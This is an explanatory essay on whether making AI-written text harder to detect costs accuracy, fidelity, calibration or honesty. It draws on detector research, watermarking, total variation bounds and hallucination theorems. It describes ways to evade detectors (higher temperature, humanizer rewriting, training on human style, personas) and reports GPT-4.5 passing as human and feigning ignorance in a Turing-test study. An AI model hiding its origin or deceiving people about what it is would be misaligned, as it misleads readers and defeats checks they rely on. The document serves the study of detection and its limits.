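# Does making AI text harder to detect make it less accurate or less honest?

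## What could be traded for what

AI-text detection is the attempt to tell whether a person or an AI model wrote a piece of text. Schools, publishers and websites use programs called detectors for this. Some people who write with AI would prefer their text to be classified as human-written, and they can change the text, or the model that writes it, until it is. These changes may make the text less accurate or less honest, a suspicion that is much older than detectors.

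In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and tries to work out which is which. He considered the objection that the interrogator could set some arithmetic, and the machine "would be unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". It would have to choose suitable kinds of mistakes, which a machine with a mechanical fault would probably fail to do.

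There seems to be an example of trading accuracy for human likeness some pages earlier in the paper. Turing's imaginary player, told to add 34957 to 70764, waits about thirty seconds and gives 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, which could be deliberate or his own, but it shows how a player could give a wrong answer to improve its chance of passing as human. In a 1952 radio discussion, the question came up of whether the machine may lie. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* quotes his answer, that it is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

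Whether AI text must become less truthful to evade detection depends largely on what the detector responds to. In Turing's arithmetic example, correct answers give the machine away, so it has to give wrong ones to hide. If its overuse of certain phrases gave it away instead, it could drop those phrases and keep its answers correct. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wrote This?*, built a detector on a cue similar to Turing's: human writing usually contains more grammatical errors than AI writing, as judged by a language model. An AI could add errors of this kind, such as misplaced commas, without making its statements false.

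### What detectors respond to

One of the earliest cues, and still a common one, is predictability. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Run a finished text through such a model and it is possible to look up the probability of each token that actually came next. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, define the log-perplexity of a text of L tokens as

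log PPL = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given everything before it. If every token had a probability of one half, the log-perplexity would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2, as though the model faced two equally likely words at every step. At one tenth per token the figures would be 2.30 and 10. People tend to pick words that surprise a model more than another model's words do. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of small, older models, give systematically lower perplexity to AI text than to human text, so a low figure counts as evidence of AI.

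Many other things affect perplexity, though. Hans and colleagues call one of them the capybara problem. GPT-4, on request, wrote a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the passage had very high perplexity under a model that was given the answer without the request. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing the text's log-perplexity by a baseline, which measures how surprising the predictions of a second, closely related model are to the first on the same text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as AI.

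Writers with a plain vocabulary have the opposite problem. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When the experimenters had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained more AI writing. Those detectors are long out of date, but the result is relevant to the tradeoff because enriching vocabulary doesn't require saying anything false.

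Perplexity doesn't directly measure truth, but factual errors can affect it. A model that has learnt the right date of an event usually assigns a lower probability to a wrong one. The error can therefore raise the text's perplexity and push its classification towards "human", just as an unexpected adjective can.

Trained classifiers learn from data which cues to use. Developers label texts of known origin as human or AI, then adjust a model until it can separate the two. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) notes that such classifiers do exceptionally well on texts that closely match their training data. *Sem-Detect* (2026) says that paraphrasing was a known weakness of early classifiers.

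The best current detectors are far better than that history suggests, and a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt now matches them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested several systems on about 36,000 documents from 24 datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the wholly AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial detector. Of 9,687 human-written documents, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. Nobody wrote a list of cues for these systems to use, so it is hard to predict whether evading them would require changing a text's facts.

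With a watermark, the maker of the model puts the cue there on purpose. In the best-known scheme, a pseudorandom rule splits the vocabulary before each word into a favoured "green" part and the rest, and the model leans slightly towards green. Whoever can reconstruct the lists counts the green words. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the test as

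z = (G − γm) / √(mγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens in a text of m tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Take 200 tokens and a vocabulary that is half green. Ordinary text should contain about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. A text with 130 lies 4.2 standard deviations out, and chance alone would produce that in fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes SynthID-Text, a watermarking scheme that runs a small tournament among candidate words, with a secret key favouring some of them. Google has used it in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic announced a version of it for every Claude model released after 2 August 2026, the day the EU's AI Act began to require machine-readable marks on AI output. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that by 8 November the company's list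 of marked models also included the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. In code or a short factual answer, where only one next word will do, the key can barely affect the choice. The signal is therefore mostly in words that could easily have been different, which are seldom the ones that give a date or a figure.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector typically gives each text a score, and somebody has to pick a threshold above which a text counts as AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two kinds of error that follow. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly calls AI, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI texts that it lets through as human. Suppose a detector scores five human texts and five AI texts out of 100, and then scores the AI texts again after somebody has tried to disguise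 them:

| Texts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human | 5, 10, 20, 30, 75 |
| AI | 40, 60, 80, 90, 95 |
| The same AI texts after evasion | 15, 25, 50, 70, 85 |

With the threshold at 55, the detector catches four of the five original AI texts but wrongly flags one human text in five. Raising the threshold to 78 eliminates these false positives, but the detector then catches only three of the AI texts.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures detectability without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The texts in the table form 25 such pairs, and before evasion the AI text scores higher in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92. Random guessing would give 0.5. After evasion, detectability is lower on both measures. The AI text scores higher in 18 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.72, and at the threshold of 78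 the detector catches one AI text instead of three.

Hans and colleagues found that AUROC is often a poor guide to how many AI texts a detector catches when its false-positive rate must stay below 1%, as it must when a flag can seriously harm a student. They used a rate of 0.01%, or one human text in ten thousand. Measuring a rate that low requires a great many texts known to be written by humans. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses applications that predate ChatGPT, where an "AI" verdict is almost certainly a false alarm. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, gave very few such verdicts, though Pangram's rate rose considerably when "mixed" verdicts were also counted. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a false-negative rate of 0.14% for Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026.

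How far to trust a detector's flag depends on the share of essays that are AI-written, not only on the false-positive rate. Schnell imagines 10,000 essays, 1% of them AI-written, and a detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI and human essays. It flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written. If half the essays were AI-written, 95% of those flagged by the same detector would be.

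The best possible performance of any detector depends on the total variation distance between human and AI writing, which measures how far apart their probability distributions are. Experiments can only measure how much AI text a particular detector catches at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Four things evasion might damage

"Worse" also needs defining, because evading detection could damage at least four things, and a text can fail on any one of them without failing on the others. The examples use the Forth Bridge, a Scottish railway bridge opened in 1890, because Turing's interrogator asked for a sonnet about it.

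A text is accurate if its statements are true. Suppose an AI draft, labeled as written by AI, gives the wrong opening year, 1880, with 60% confidence. Suppose also that the model is right 60% of the time when it states that level of confidence. A rewriting tool changes the phrasing but keeps the year, the 60% and the label. The rewritten text is still inaccurate, although it is faithful to the draft, calibrated and honest about its origin.

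Fidelity is whether a rewritten text keeps the meaning of its source, true or not. Suppose a tool rewrites "The bridge opened in 1890" as "The bridge is in Scotland", with the same confidence and under the same label. Both sentences are true, but the rewrite fails on fidelity because it drops the date. A tool that silently corrected 1880 to 1890 would also fail on fidelity, even though it improved accuracy. This strict standard makes sense for a quotation or a witness statement, which should record what the person said even if it was wrong.

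Calibration is the match between the confidence a model gives or expresses and how often it is right. A model that answers a hundred questions about bridges correctly, but says each time that it is 60% sure, is poorly calibrated. A faithful rewrite of those answers will be poorly calibrated too, even if it is honestly labeled. Overconfidence is the more familiar failure, and a rewrite can create it by removing every "probably", even if all the dates stay the same.

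Honesty about origin means not leading a reader to believe that a human wrote what an AI wrote. If an AI article about the bridge carries an invented person's byline, but every sentence in it is true, faithful to the draft and properly hedged, it fails only on honesty about origin. If the invented author also recalls crossing the bridge as a boy, the article contains a false statement, so it is also less accurate.

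Honesty about a text's origin is different from detectability. Schnell's essay ends with a long account of which AI systems helped with it and how, so readers of that account would not be misled about the essay's origin even if every detector classified it as human-written. A student who hands in raw chatbot output as her own is dishonest even if a detector easily catches her. Making text harder to detect removes a check that readers could otherwise run themselves, and how much that matters depends on what the writer tells them.

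Whether an AI wrote a text is also not always a yes-or-no question. Desai and colleagues judge a text's prose and its ideas separately, since a person can supply either one and a model the other. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a watermark shows that a model was involved, not that it wrote the text, so a text written by a person and only edited by the model can carry one too.

### Four routes to lower detectability

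The simplest way to make a model's text less predictable is to raise its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. This can make the text less accurate. Suppose a model completing "the Forth Bridge opened in" gives the correct year, 1890, a probability of 80% and each of four wrong years 5%. Doubling the temperature from its neutral value of 1 lowers the probability of the correct year to 50%. The same change does no harm when the choice is between "large" and "big", so the loss of accuracy depends on how often the model is choosing between facts rather than phrasings. If anyone uses those probabilities to measure the model's confidence, raising the temperature may also make that measure less well calibrated.

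Training changes the model itself, making its habits more like those of human writers. Human writing contains errors and overconfidence, and a model could pick these up along with the style, which would make it less accurate and less well calibrated. Turing similarly thought that a machine prepared by teaching would need no special coaching in fallibility, because learnt processes "do not produce a hundred per cent certainty of result". (The printed sentence says the fallibility would be "omitted", which seems inconsistent with the reason he gives.) Training could in principle copy human style without the errors, but somebody would have to separate the two.

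Rewriting means rephrasing a finished text, which is the service commercial humanizers sell. It threatens fidelity most directly, because any rephrased sentence could lose a qualification or swap a name. Where the source was right, lost fidelity often means lost accuracy too. The vocabulary experiment with the non-native speakers' essays shows that a rewrite can substantially change detector results, but it was not designed to measure changes in content.

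A persona is an instruction to the model to write as a particular human being. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at once and then say which was the human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was judged human in 36% of its games when told to pass as human without a persona, and in 73% when given one. A model that passes as human misleads people about what it is, at least outside a game whose players know that one of the two is a machine. It may also become less accurate. Judges who based their verdict on a player's lack of knowledge were among the most often right, and Jones and Bergen observe that a model therefore has to feign ignorance of things most people do not know, much as Turing suggested a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid detection.

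### What would count as a tradeoff

There is a tradeoff if making a system's text harder to detect also makes it worse on a specified outcome. To show one, an experimenter keeps the model and the questions or source texts fixed, changes one thing, and measures both how often a named detector catches the text at a fixed false-positive rate and how well the text does on the outcome, such as the share of its statements that are true. The experimenter has to name the detector because text can evade one and not another. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked well on text from a humanizer that made other detectors less reliable.

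In Jones and Bergen's experiment, human judges tried to spot GPT-4.5 with and without a persona. The win rates show that the persona made the model harder to spot. They don't measure whether it also said more false things, so they can't establish a loss of accuracy.

Nemecek and colleagues measured both detectability and quality, but they tried to make text easier to detect rather than harder. They generated text from two openly available models with and without the SynthID-Text watermark, which is designed to make text easier to detect. Because models sample at random, it makes sense to compare the watermark's effect with that of changing the random seed. On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than a new seed did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's, while detection stayed near chance. The only measurable difference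 in correctness therefore favored the unmarked version, whereas under Turing's bargain the less detectable version would do worse.

A positive result in such an experiment shows that one change, applied at one strength, made the text less accurate or less honest. Another way of reaching the same detection rate might avoid that loss. A single clear case of text that became harder to detect without becoming less accurate or less honest would show that the loss is not inevitable.

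Much of the apparent evidence compares different tools rather than different settings of one tool, and finds that the tools that evade detection better make more errors. This evidence is weaker because the tools differ in many other ways. Suppose tool A runs on an old, weak model and tool B on a strong one, and each has a gentle and an aggressive setting. A detector catches A's text 40% of the time on the gentle setting and 20% on the aggressive one, and A garbles ten facts in a hundred on both. The detector catches B's text 80% and 60% of the time, and B garbles two facts in a hundred on both. Comparing the tools suggests that better evasion adds eight errors per hundred facts, but switching either tool from gentle to aggressive adds none. A's text may be harder to detect simply because it looks unlike the AI text on which the detector was trained.

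The opposite mistake is also possible. If stronger models are both harder to detect and more accurate, a comparison across tools will make evasion look harmless even when it makes every tool less accurate. General capability is a likely cause, since it improves many skills together. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a model's overall capability and its skill at judging whether humans or AI had supplied a text's prose and ideas. The market also distorts the comparison. Tools that neither evade detectors nor get facts right will soon lose their customers. Among the tools that survive, those weak on one count will tend to be strong on the other, even if none of them gave up accuracy to evade detection.

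## What probability theory forces and what it leaves open

Probability theory is enough to answer part of the question without experiments. It determines how well the best possible detector could do, and from that we can work out which ways of making text harder to detect must also make it less accurate.

### The error no detector can avoid

Schnell describes the two sources of text as lotteries. P_H(x) is the probability that the human lottery produces exactly the text x, and P_A(x) is the probability that the AI lottery does. If a fair coin toss decides which lottery supplies the text, and the detector has the exact values of both probabilities for every text, its best policy is to choose whichever source was more likely to produce x. The probability that x is produced and the detector is wrong about it is then half the smaller of the two probabilities, or ½ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)}. Adding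 this up over all possible texts gives the smallest average error that any detector can achieve.

The sum of those minimums is the overlap between human and AI writing. Total variation distance, or TV, measures their separation:

TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

Here Σ means adding up over all possible texts, and the bars mean the size of the difference regardless of its sign. The smaller of two numbers is always half their sum minus half the gap between them. Since the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1, the overlap comes to 1 − TV, and so

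smallest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Suppose there are only three possible texts. People write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the AI writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The TV is 0.3, so even the ideal detector is wrong 35% of the time. If the TV were 0, it could do no better than chance. It could always be right only if the TV were 1, meaning that no text could come from both a person and the AI.

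Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, showed that TV also limits a detector's AUROC. At any threshold, the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most the TV. Averaging that ceiling over all false-positive rates gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Catching 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

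Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder over time because they assumed that more advanced models would imitate people more closely. Their estimates of total variation (TV) shrank as model size increased across four versions of GPT-2. But the assumption only fits models that do nothing but imitate. If a model gets more facts right than people do, its text differs from human writing in that respect, even if the prose sounds natural.

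Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, showed that the better a model predicts human text, the harder its output is to tell from human text. This earlier version of the theory did not account for whether a text is correct. They noted that many practical fake-news detectors do consider correctness, but that nobody had yet worked out how to include such knowledge in the theory.

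The formula for TV does allow for this, because it compares whole texts. "The bridge opened in 1890" and "The bridge opened in 1880" are two different texts, each with its own probability under each source. A detector that looks only at style treats them as the same. As Schnell notes, a cruder score can lose some of the separation between the sources but can't add any. The distance measured from style alone, or from facts alone, is therefore at most the full TV.

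### A judge who checks facts

Suppose a text contains 100 factual claims, and a judge can look up every one. Human writers get each claim wrong 10% of the time and the model 2% of the time, independently of the other claims. The judge ignores style, counts the errors, and calls the text machine-written if there are few enough of them:

| Errors allowed for a "machine" verdict | Human texts misjudged | Machine texts missed |
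|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 3 or fewer | 0.8% | 14% |
| None | 0.003% | 87% |

The cut-off of five gives the lowest average error, about 3.7%, which corresponds to a TV of 0.93. A school would want a stricter cut-off. At the false-positive rate that Hans and colleagues used, one human text in ten thousand, the judge could call only flawless texts machine-written and would catch 13% of the model's texts.

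Rewording can't help the model here, because the judge's error rates are the same in any style as long as true claims stay true and false ones stay false. To get past her, the model has to be wrong more often. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much more often. In its setup, an adversary can replace each of the model's choices, with some fixed probability, by anything at all. Detection becomes impossible once that probability reaches 1 − 1/R, where R is the largest ratio, across all choices, of the model's probability of making a choice to the probability that people make it, using the human source the model most resembles.

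If each claim is either right or wrong, and the model is right 98% of the time and people 90%, then R is 98/90 and the critical probability is about 8.2%. A model that replaced that share of its claims with false ones would be right exactly 90% of the time, and the judge could not distinguish its text from a person's. If it replaced any fewer, the judge could still distinguish them given a long enough text.

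The example depends on several assumptions, including the doubtful one that errors are independent. Someone who misreads a source may get five related claims wrong at once. If errors always came in blocks of five, at the same overall rates, the cut-off of five errors would misclassify 39% of human texts and 6% of machine texts, raising the average misclassification rate from 3.7% to about 23%.

The judge also needs to know which humans she is comparing the model with. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, because a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist revising a paper write very differently. A careful expert who gets only 2% of claims wrong would be called a machine 98.5% of the time. A model imitating such an expert would not need to add errors.

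The most important assumption is that somebody checks the facts. Current detectors mostly respond to style. The seven that Li and colleagues tested, including Binoculars, all calculate their scores from the probabilities that a language model assigns to words, and none of them looks up facts. A general-purpose model used as a detector, like Gemini 4 Carbon in Desai and colleagues' test, encodes many facts and could in principle use them, but nobody has shown that its verdicts depend on them.

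A judge who can ask questions needs far fewer claims. Schnell points out that Turing's interrogator chooses her evidence, so she can look for questions on which people and machines differ most. Suppose she finds questions that people get wrong half the time and the model never does. Only one person in 32 would answer five in a row correctly, so she would learn more from five answers than she did from the hundred claims.

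### Small differences add up

A single claim is almost useless to the judge. The TV is 0.08, the difference between the two error rates, so the lowest average error she can achieve is 46%. That minimum falls to 27% with ten claims and 3.7% with a hundred.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed that the same happens with any lasting difference between human and AI text, including differences of style. Their example was a social media account with many posts, all by a person or all by a bot. If the TV for a single post is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is about 0.6, which is little better than guessing. But the TV between collections of independent posts approaches 1 exponentially as the number of posts grows. If the TV for one sample is δ, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, so halving δ means collecting about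 four times as much text.

In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two independent passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still improved as the texts got longer.

More text adds less evidence when its parts depend on one another, as the blocks of five errors did. Chakraborty and colleagues proved a version of their result for dependent samples, in which stronger dependence means more samples are needed. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) covers another complication, which is that some sentences in a machine text may be just what a person would have written. Those sentences add length but no evidence, so the detector has to rely on the rest.

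A writer who wants to hide AI use therefore has to match human writing much more closely. A method that evades a detector on one essay may fail over a term's worth of essays, even if no single essay looks suspicious. Similarly, a model that is only slightly more reliable than people could pass as human on one text, but a fact-checker could still detect it over a year of articles.

### Rewriting with the meaning fixed

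Making text hard to detect by its style is a different problem, because the model can change its wording without changing its claims. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that, under certain conditions, repeated rewriting brings machine text arbitrarily close to human text while preserving its meaning.

The setup is an answer with a fixed number of sentences in a fixed order. Each sentence has a finite list of allowed phrasings, and every combination of phrasings must be a good answer with the same meaning. Each rewriting step picks a sentence at random and draws a new phrasing for it, favoring phrasings that make the whole text more probable under a scoring language model. An acceptance rule may then reject the change.

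If the one-sentence changes that the acceptance rule allows can turn any complete version of the answer into any other, then after enough steps the starting version no longer matters. The probability of ending with each version then depends on the scoring model and on how strong the preference is, and no longer on the machine's original habits. If these final probabilities match those of human writers, a judge of style can't tell the machine's answers from theirs.

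The number of steps depends on how well connected the roads are. In the simplest case, where the sentences don't affect each other's scores, Ponde and colleagues show that

TV ≤ n × e^(−τk/n)

where n is the number of sentences, k the number of attempted rewrites and τ the share of attempts that the rule accepts. For an answer of 20 sentences with every attempt accepted, about 150 attempts are enough to bring the TV to the target below 0.01. If the rule accepts only one attempt in four, it takes about 600. A stricter rule makes the disguise slower to achieve in this case, but not less accurate. If the rule is so strict that it cuts the towns into separate groups, the text stays in the group where it started and may never come to resemble human writing.

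The proof assumes that rewriting preserves the meaning. It requires every allowed version to reach a minimum score for preserving meaning, so the result is only as reliable as that score. If a scoring program accepted 1880 in place of 1890, the proof would still hold even though the text was wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how often real rewriting tools make such changes.

Some combinations of phrasings are also likely to fail. One version of the first sentence might introduce an abbreviation that another leaves out. A second sentence that uses the abbreviation would make sense only after the version that introduces it. One could rule out such combinations, but the theorem as stated doesn't allow for it.

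More seriously, the human distribution has to lie within the allowed phrasings. People reorder their points, merge sentences and digress, while the model of rewriting keeps the number and order of sentences fixed. If 30% of human answers do something that no allowed version does, the TV can't fall below 0.3, because the judge can call all of those answers human without error. More rewriting within the same set of phrasings wouldn't lower this minimum, but a larger set might.

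The main version of the result also assumes that a single number, the same for every topic, describes how strongly human writers favor phrasings to which the scoring model assigns higher probability. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that training the scoring model on human text doesn't guarantee this. They give a second version without the assumption, but the number of human examples it needs grows with the number of possible texts. Five phrasings for each of 20 sentences give about 95 trillion possible texts. Their paper proves that text can in principle be disguised without losing meaning, but it includes no experiments to show whether any tool achieves this.

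The result is consistent with the example of the fact-checking judge, because Ponde and colleagues compare machine texts only with human texts that express the same content. A human text that gets the year of the bridge wrong has different content from a machine text that gets it right, so the two aren't compared. Suppose the rewriting works perfectly, so that for any given content the machine's wording has exactly the human distribution. The TV between the two sources then equals the TV between the contents they express. If the contents differ only in how many of the 100 claims are wrong, the TV is 0.93, and the fact-checker can detect all of that difference while the judge of style can detect none of it.

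A text can also evade a particular style detector while its style is still far from human. Li and colleagues improved all seven of their detectors by limiting how strongly any single word could count as evidence of a human author. When they replaced 20% of each machine text with human passages at random positions, this limit raised Binoculars' detection rate by 27 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 5%. The original Binoculars had missed evidence in these texts, and none of that evidence concerned facts.

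### Why calibrated models must hallucinate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a language model that is well calibrated after its initial training will make some false statements, even if everything in its training data is true. But being calibrated is not the same as resembling human text, so the theorem does not show that a more human-like model must produce more falsehoods.

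The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out, which a model can learn only by coming across it. Arithmetic is different, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to new sums. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that follow from a rule.

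The key quantity is the monofact rate, the share of the training data made up of facts that appear exactly once. If the data contain 1,000 mentions of facts, and 200 of those facts appear only once, the monofact rate is 20%. By a classical result in statistics, this is also a good estimate of the chance that the next fact from the same source would be new. At least roughly 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that weren't in its training data. Among the possible statements of this kind, false ones vastly outnumber true ones, and the model has no way to distinguish them, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

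Calibration has a special meaning here. Take all the statements that the model generates with some probability z. If the model is calibrated, their average probability in the language it learned from is also z. Kalai and Vempala measure how far a model departs from this with a miscalibration score from 0 to 1. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√N

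where N is the number of training documents. With a million documents, a monofact rate of 20%, no miscalibration and a million possible falsehoods for every truth, at least 19% of the model's statements are hallucinations.

The bound also requires that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true and equally common. *Innovation* (2026) points out that if some unseen facts can be more common than others, the error term grows with the training set, and the bound eventually guarantees nothing. The bound is also weak when falsehoods don't outnumber truths by enough. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term alone is 0.82.

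In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) obtained a more general bound that does cover birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model trained only to continue text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound allows for prompts and for models that can decline to answer. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is a very poor model of language.

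Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the original theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which choose each word based on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts such as an actor, a director and a year. They varied the monofact rate by changing how often facts were repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

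They then deliberately made models less calibrated by showing them a few training examples many more times. In one run, T5-Small trained on invented biographies with a monofact rate of about 28%. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut its hallucinations by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. These are small, old models working on tidy artificial facts, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

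### Why the theorem doesn't make undetectable text false

Kalai and Vempala's calibration concerns which statements a model makes and how often, not how it words them. A calibrated model can therefore write in a style that any detector would recognize. Its statements don't have to resemble human ones either. A model that generated every possible statement with equal probability would count as perfectly calibrated, but almost everything it wrote would be false, and a fact-checker would spot it immediately.

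A model that copied human writing perfectly would also be calibrated. The theorem assumes that human texts contain no falsehoods, so under that assumption the model would be both undetectable and free of hallucinations. But Kalai and colleagues note that a model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly.

In that idealized world, hallucinations make a model easier to detect. People there never state falsehoods, so if 20% of a model's statements are false, the TV between its statements and theirs is at least 0.2. Miscalibration also makes the model's text differ from human text, and the TV is at least as large as the miscalibration score when statements are grouped by their exact probability. Ignoring small terms in the bound, the hallucination rate and the miscalibration score must add up to at least the monofact rate, so at least one of them must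 be at least half the monofact rate. If the monofact rate is 20%, the TV for a single statement is at least 0.1, so a judge who knew how often people make each statement could detect the model by collecting enough of its statements.

A model can avoid hallucinations by limiting its output to what it has learned well, but then it covers a narrower range than people do. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies this conflict between validity and breadth. It describes an algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that eventually generates only valid text, but from an ever narrower part of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines how broad such an algorithm could be. Narrow output can also make a model detectable, even if everything it writes is true. If a model kept reciting the same thousand true facts, a reader with enough of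 its output would notice. Miao and Kearns warn that their method may similarly incline a model to bring up the facts it saw most often.

The theorem also has little bearing on how a typical writer using AI would try to evade a detector. It applies to a model generating statements from what it learned in training, not to one rewording a correct draft that someone has supplied. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a source it has been given, because the model could compare its output with the source and discard any mistakes.

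### Which tradeoff is forced

A judge can use any checkable property of a text as a detector, so the share of AI texts with that property can differ from the share of human texts with it by at most the TV. Suppose 30% of human texts contain at least one factual error, and an AI's texts are so well disguised that even an ideal judge of both style and facts is wrong 45% of the time. The TV is then 0.1, so at least 20% of the AI's texts must contain an error. If no judge could do better than chance, exactly 30% of the AI's texts would have to contain one.

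A model that is more accurate than the people it imitates cannot avoid this tradeoff. A less accurate model, such as one with errors in 50% of its texts, has to become more accurate before it can pass as human to this judge. The effect depends on the accuracy of the people the judge compares the model with, so a model that imitates careful experts has to give up less accuracy than one that imitates the average writer.

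A model need not lose accuracy to fool a judge that looks only at style. Imagine a model that takes every fact from a reliable reference work and words it exactly as people who know that fact would. If people's style doesn't depend on whether they have their facts right, the judge can do no better than chance, and every statement is true. If it does, the model can keep its facts and copy the overall mix of human styles, including those that usually come with mistakes. Such a model may be difficult to find, but its existence shows that accuracy and a human style are logically compatible.

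Calibration is easier to harm, because wording also conveys confidence. Suppose people write "probably" in front of 30% of their claims and are right about 70% of those, while the model is right about 98% of all its claims. To match the human style exactly, the model has to write "probably" just as often. Its claims are as accurate as before, but it is now poorly calibrated, and readers will trust many of its claims less than they should.

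Whether text can be both undetectable and honest about its origin depends on what the judge sees. If the text includes an honest label saying that an AI wrote it, the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is close to 1, and a judge who reads and believes the label can tell the source. A separate label, such as a cover note to the teacher, discloses the source without making the text itself easier to detect.

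## Experiments that change how randomly the model samples

Changing how a model samples changes only the rule for picking the next token, not what the model has learned. If its text then becomes less accurate, the new rule must be the cause.

### One setting for words and facts

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The program running the model turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the formula

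pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

where T is the temperature, and then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, and one above 1 narrows them. At temperature 0 the program simply takes the token with the highest score every time, which researchers call greedy decoding.

Suppose a model is about to give the year in which the Forth Bridge opened. To keep things simple, treat a year as one token and suppose that only three candidates matter:

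| Temperature | 1890 (score 4) | 1880 (score 2) | 1882 (score 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

The effect is larger in longer texts. If an article contains ten dates like this one, the chance that all ten are right is 81% at temperature 0.5, 18% at temperature 1 and 1% at temperature 2.

The formula uses only the tokens' scores, so it treats facts and phrasings the same way. A fact is safe only if the correct token scores far above the others. If 1890 had a score of 12 instead of 4, its probability would still be 98.9% at temperature 2. Synonyms tend to have similar scores, while the correct token for a well-learned fact has a large lead, so a moderate temperature can vary the wording a great deal without changing such facts. It is more likely to change facts that the model has only partly learned.

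Randomness can also improve accuracy. If the model wrongly ranked 1880 first and the correct year, 1890, second, greedy decoding would always give the wrong year, while sampling would give the right one 11% of the time at temperature 1 and 23% at temperature 2. But a reasonably good model's first choice is right more often than not, so more randomness should usually reduce accuracy.

High temperatures are much more destructive in practice than in the example with three dates, because real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens. Suppose the right word has a probability of 90% at temperature 1, and a thousand unsuitable words share the other 10% equally. At temperature 1.3, the right word's probability falls to 52%. At temperature 2 it is 9%, and the unsuitable words have a combined probability of 91%, although each one is still very unlikely.

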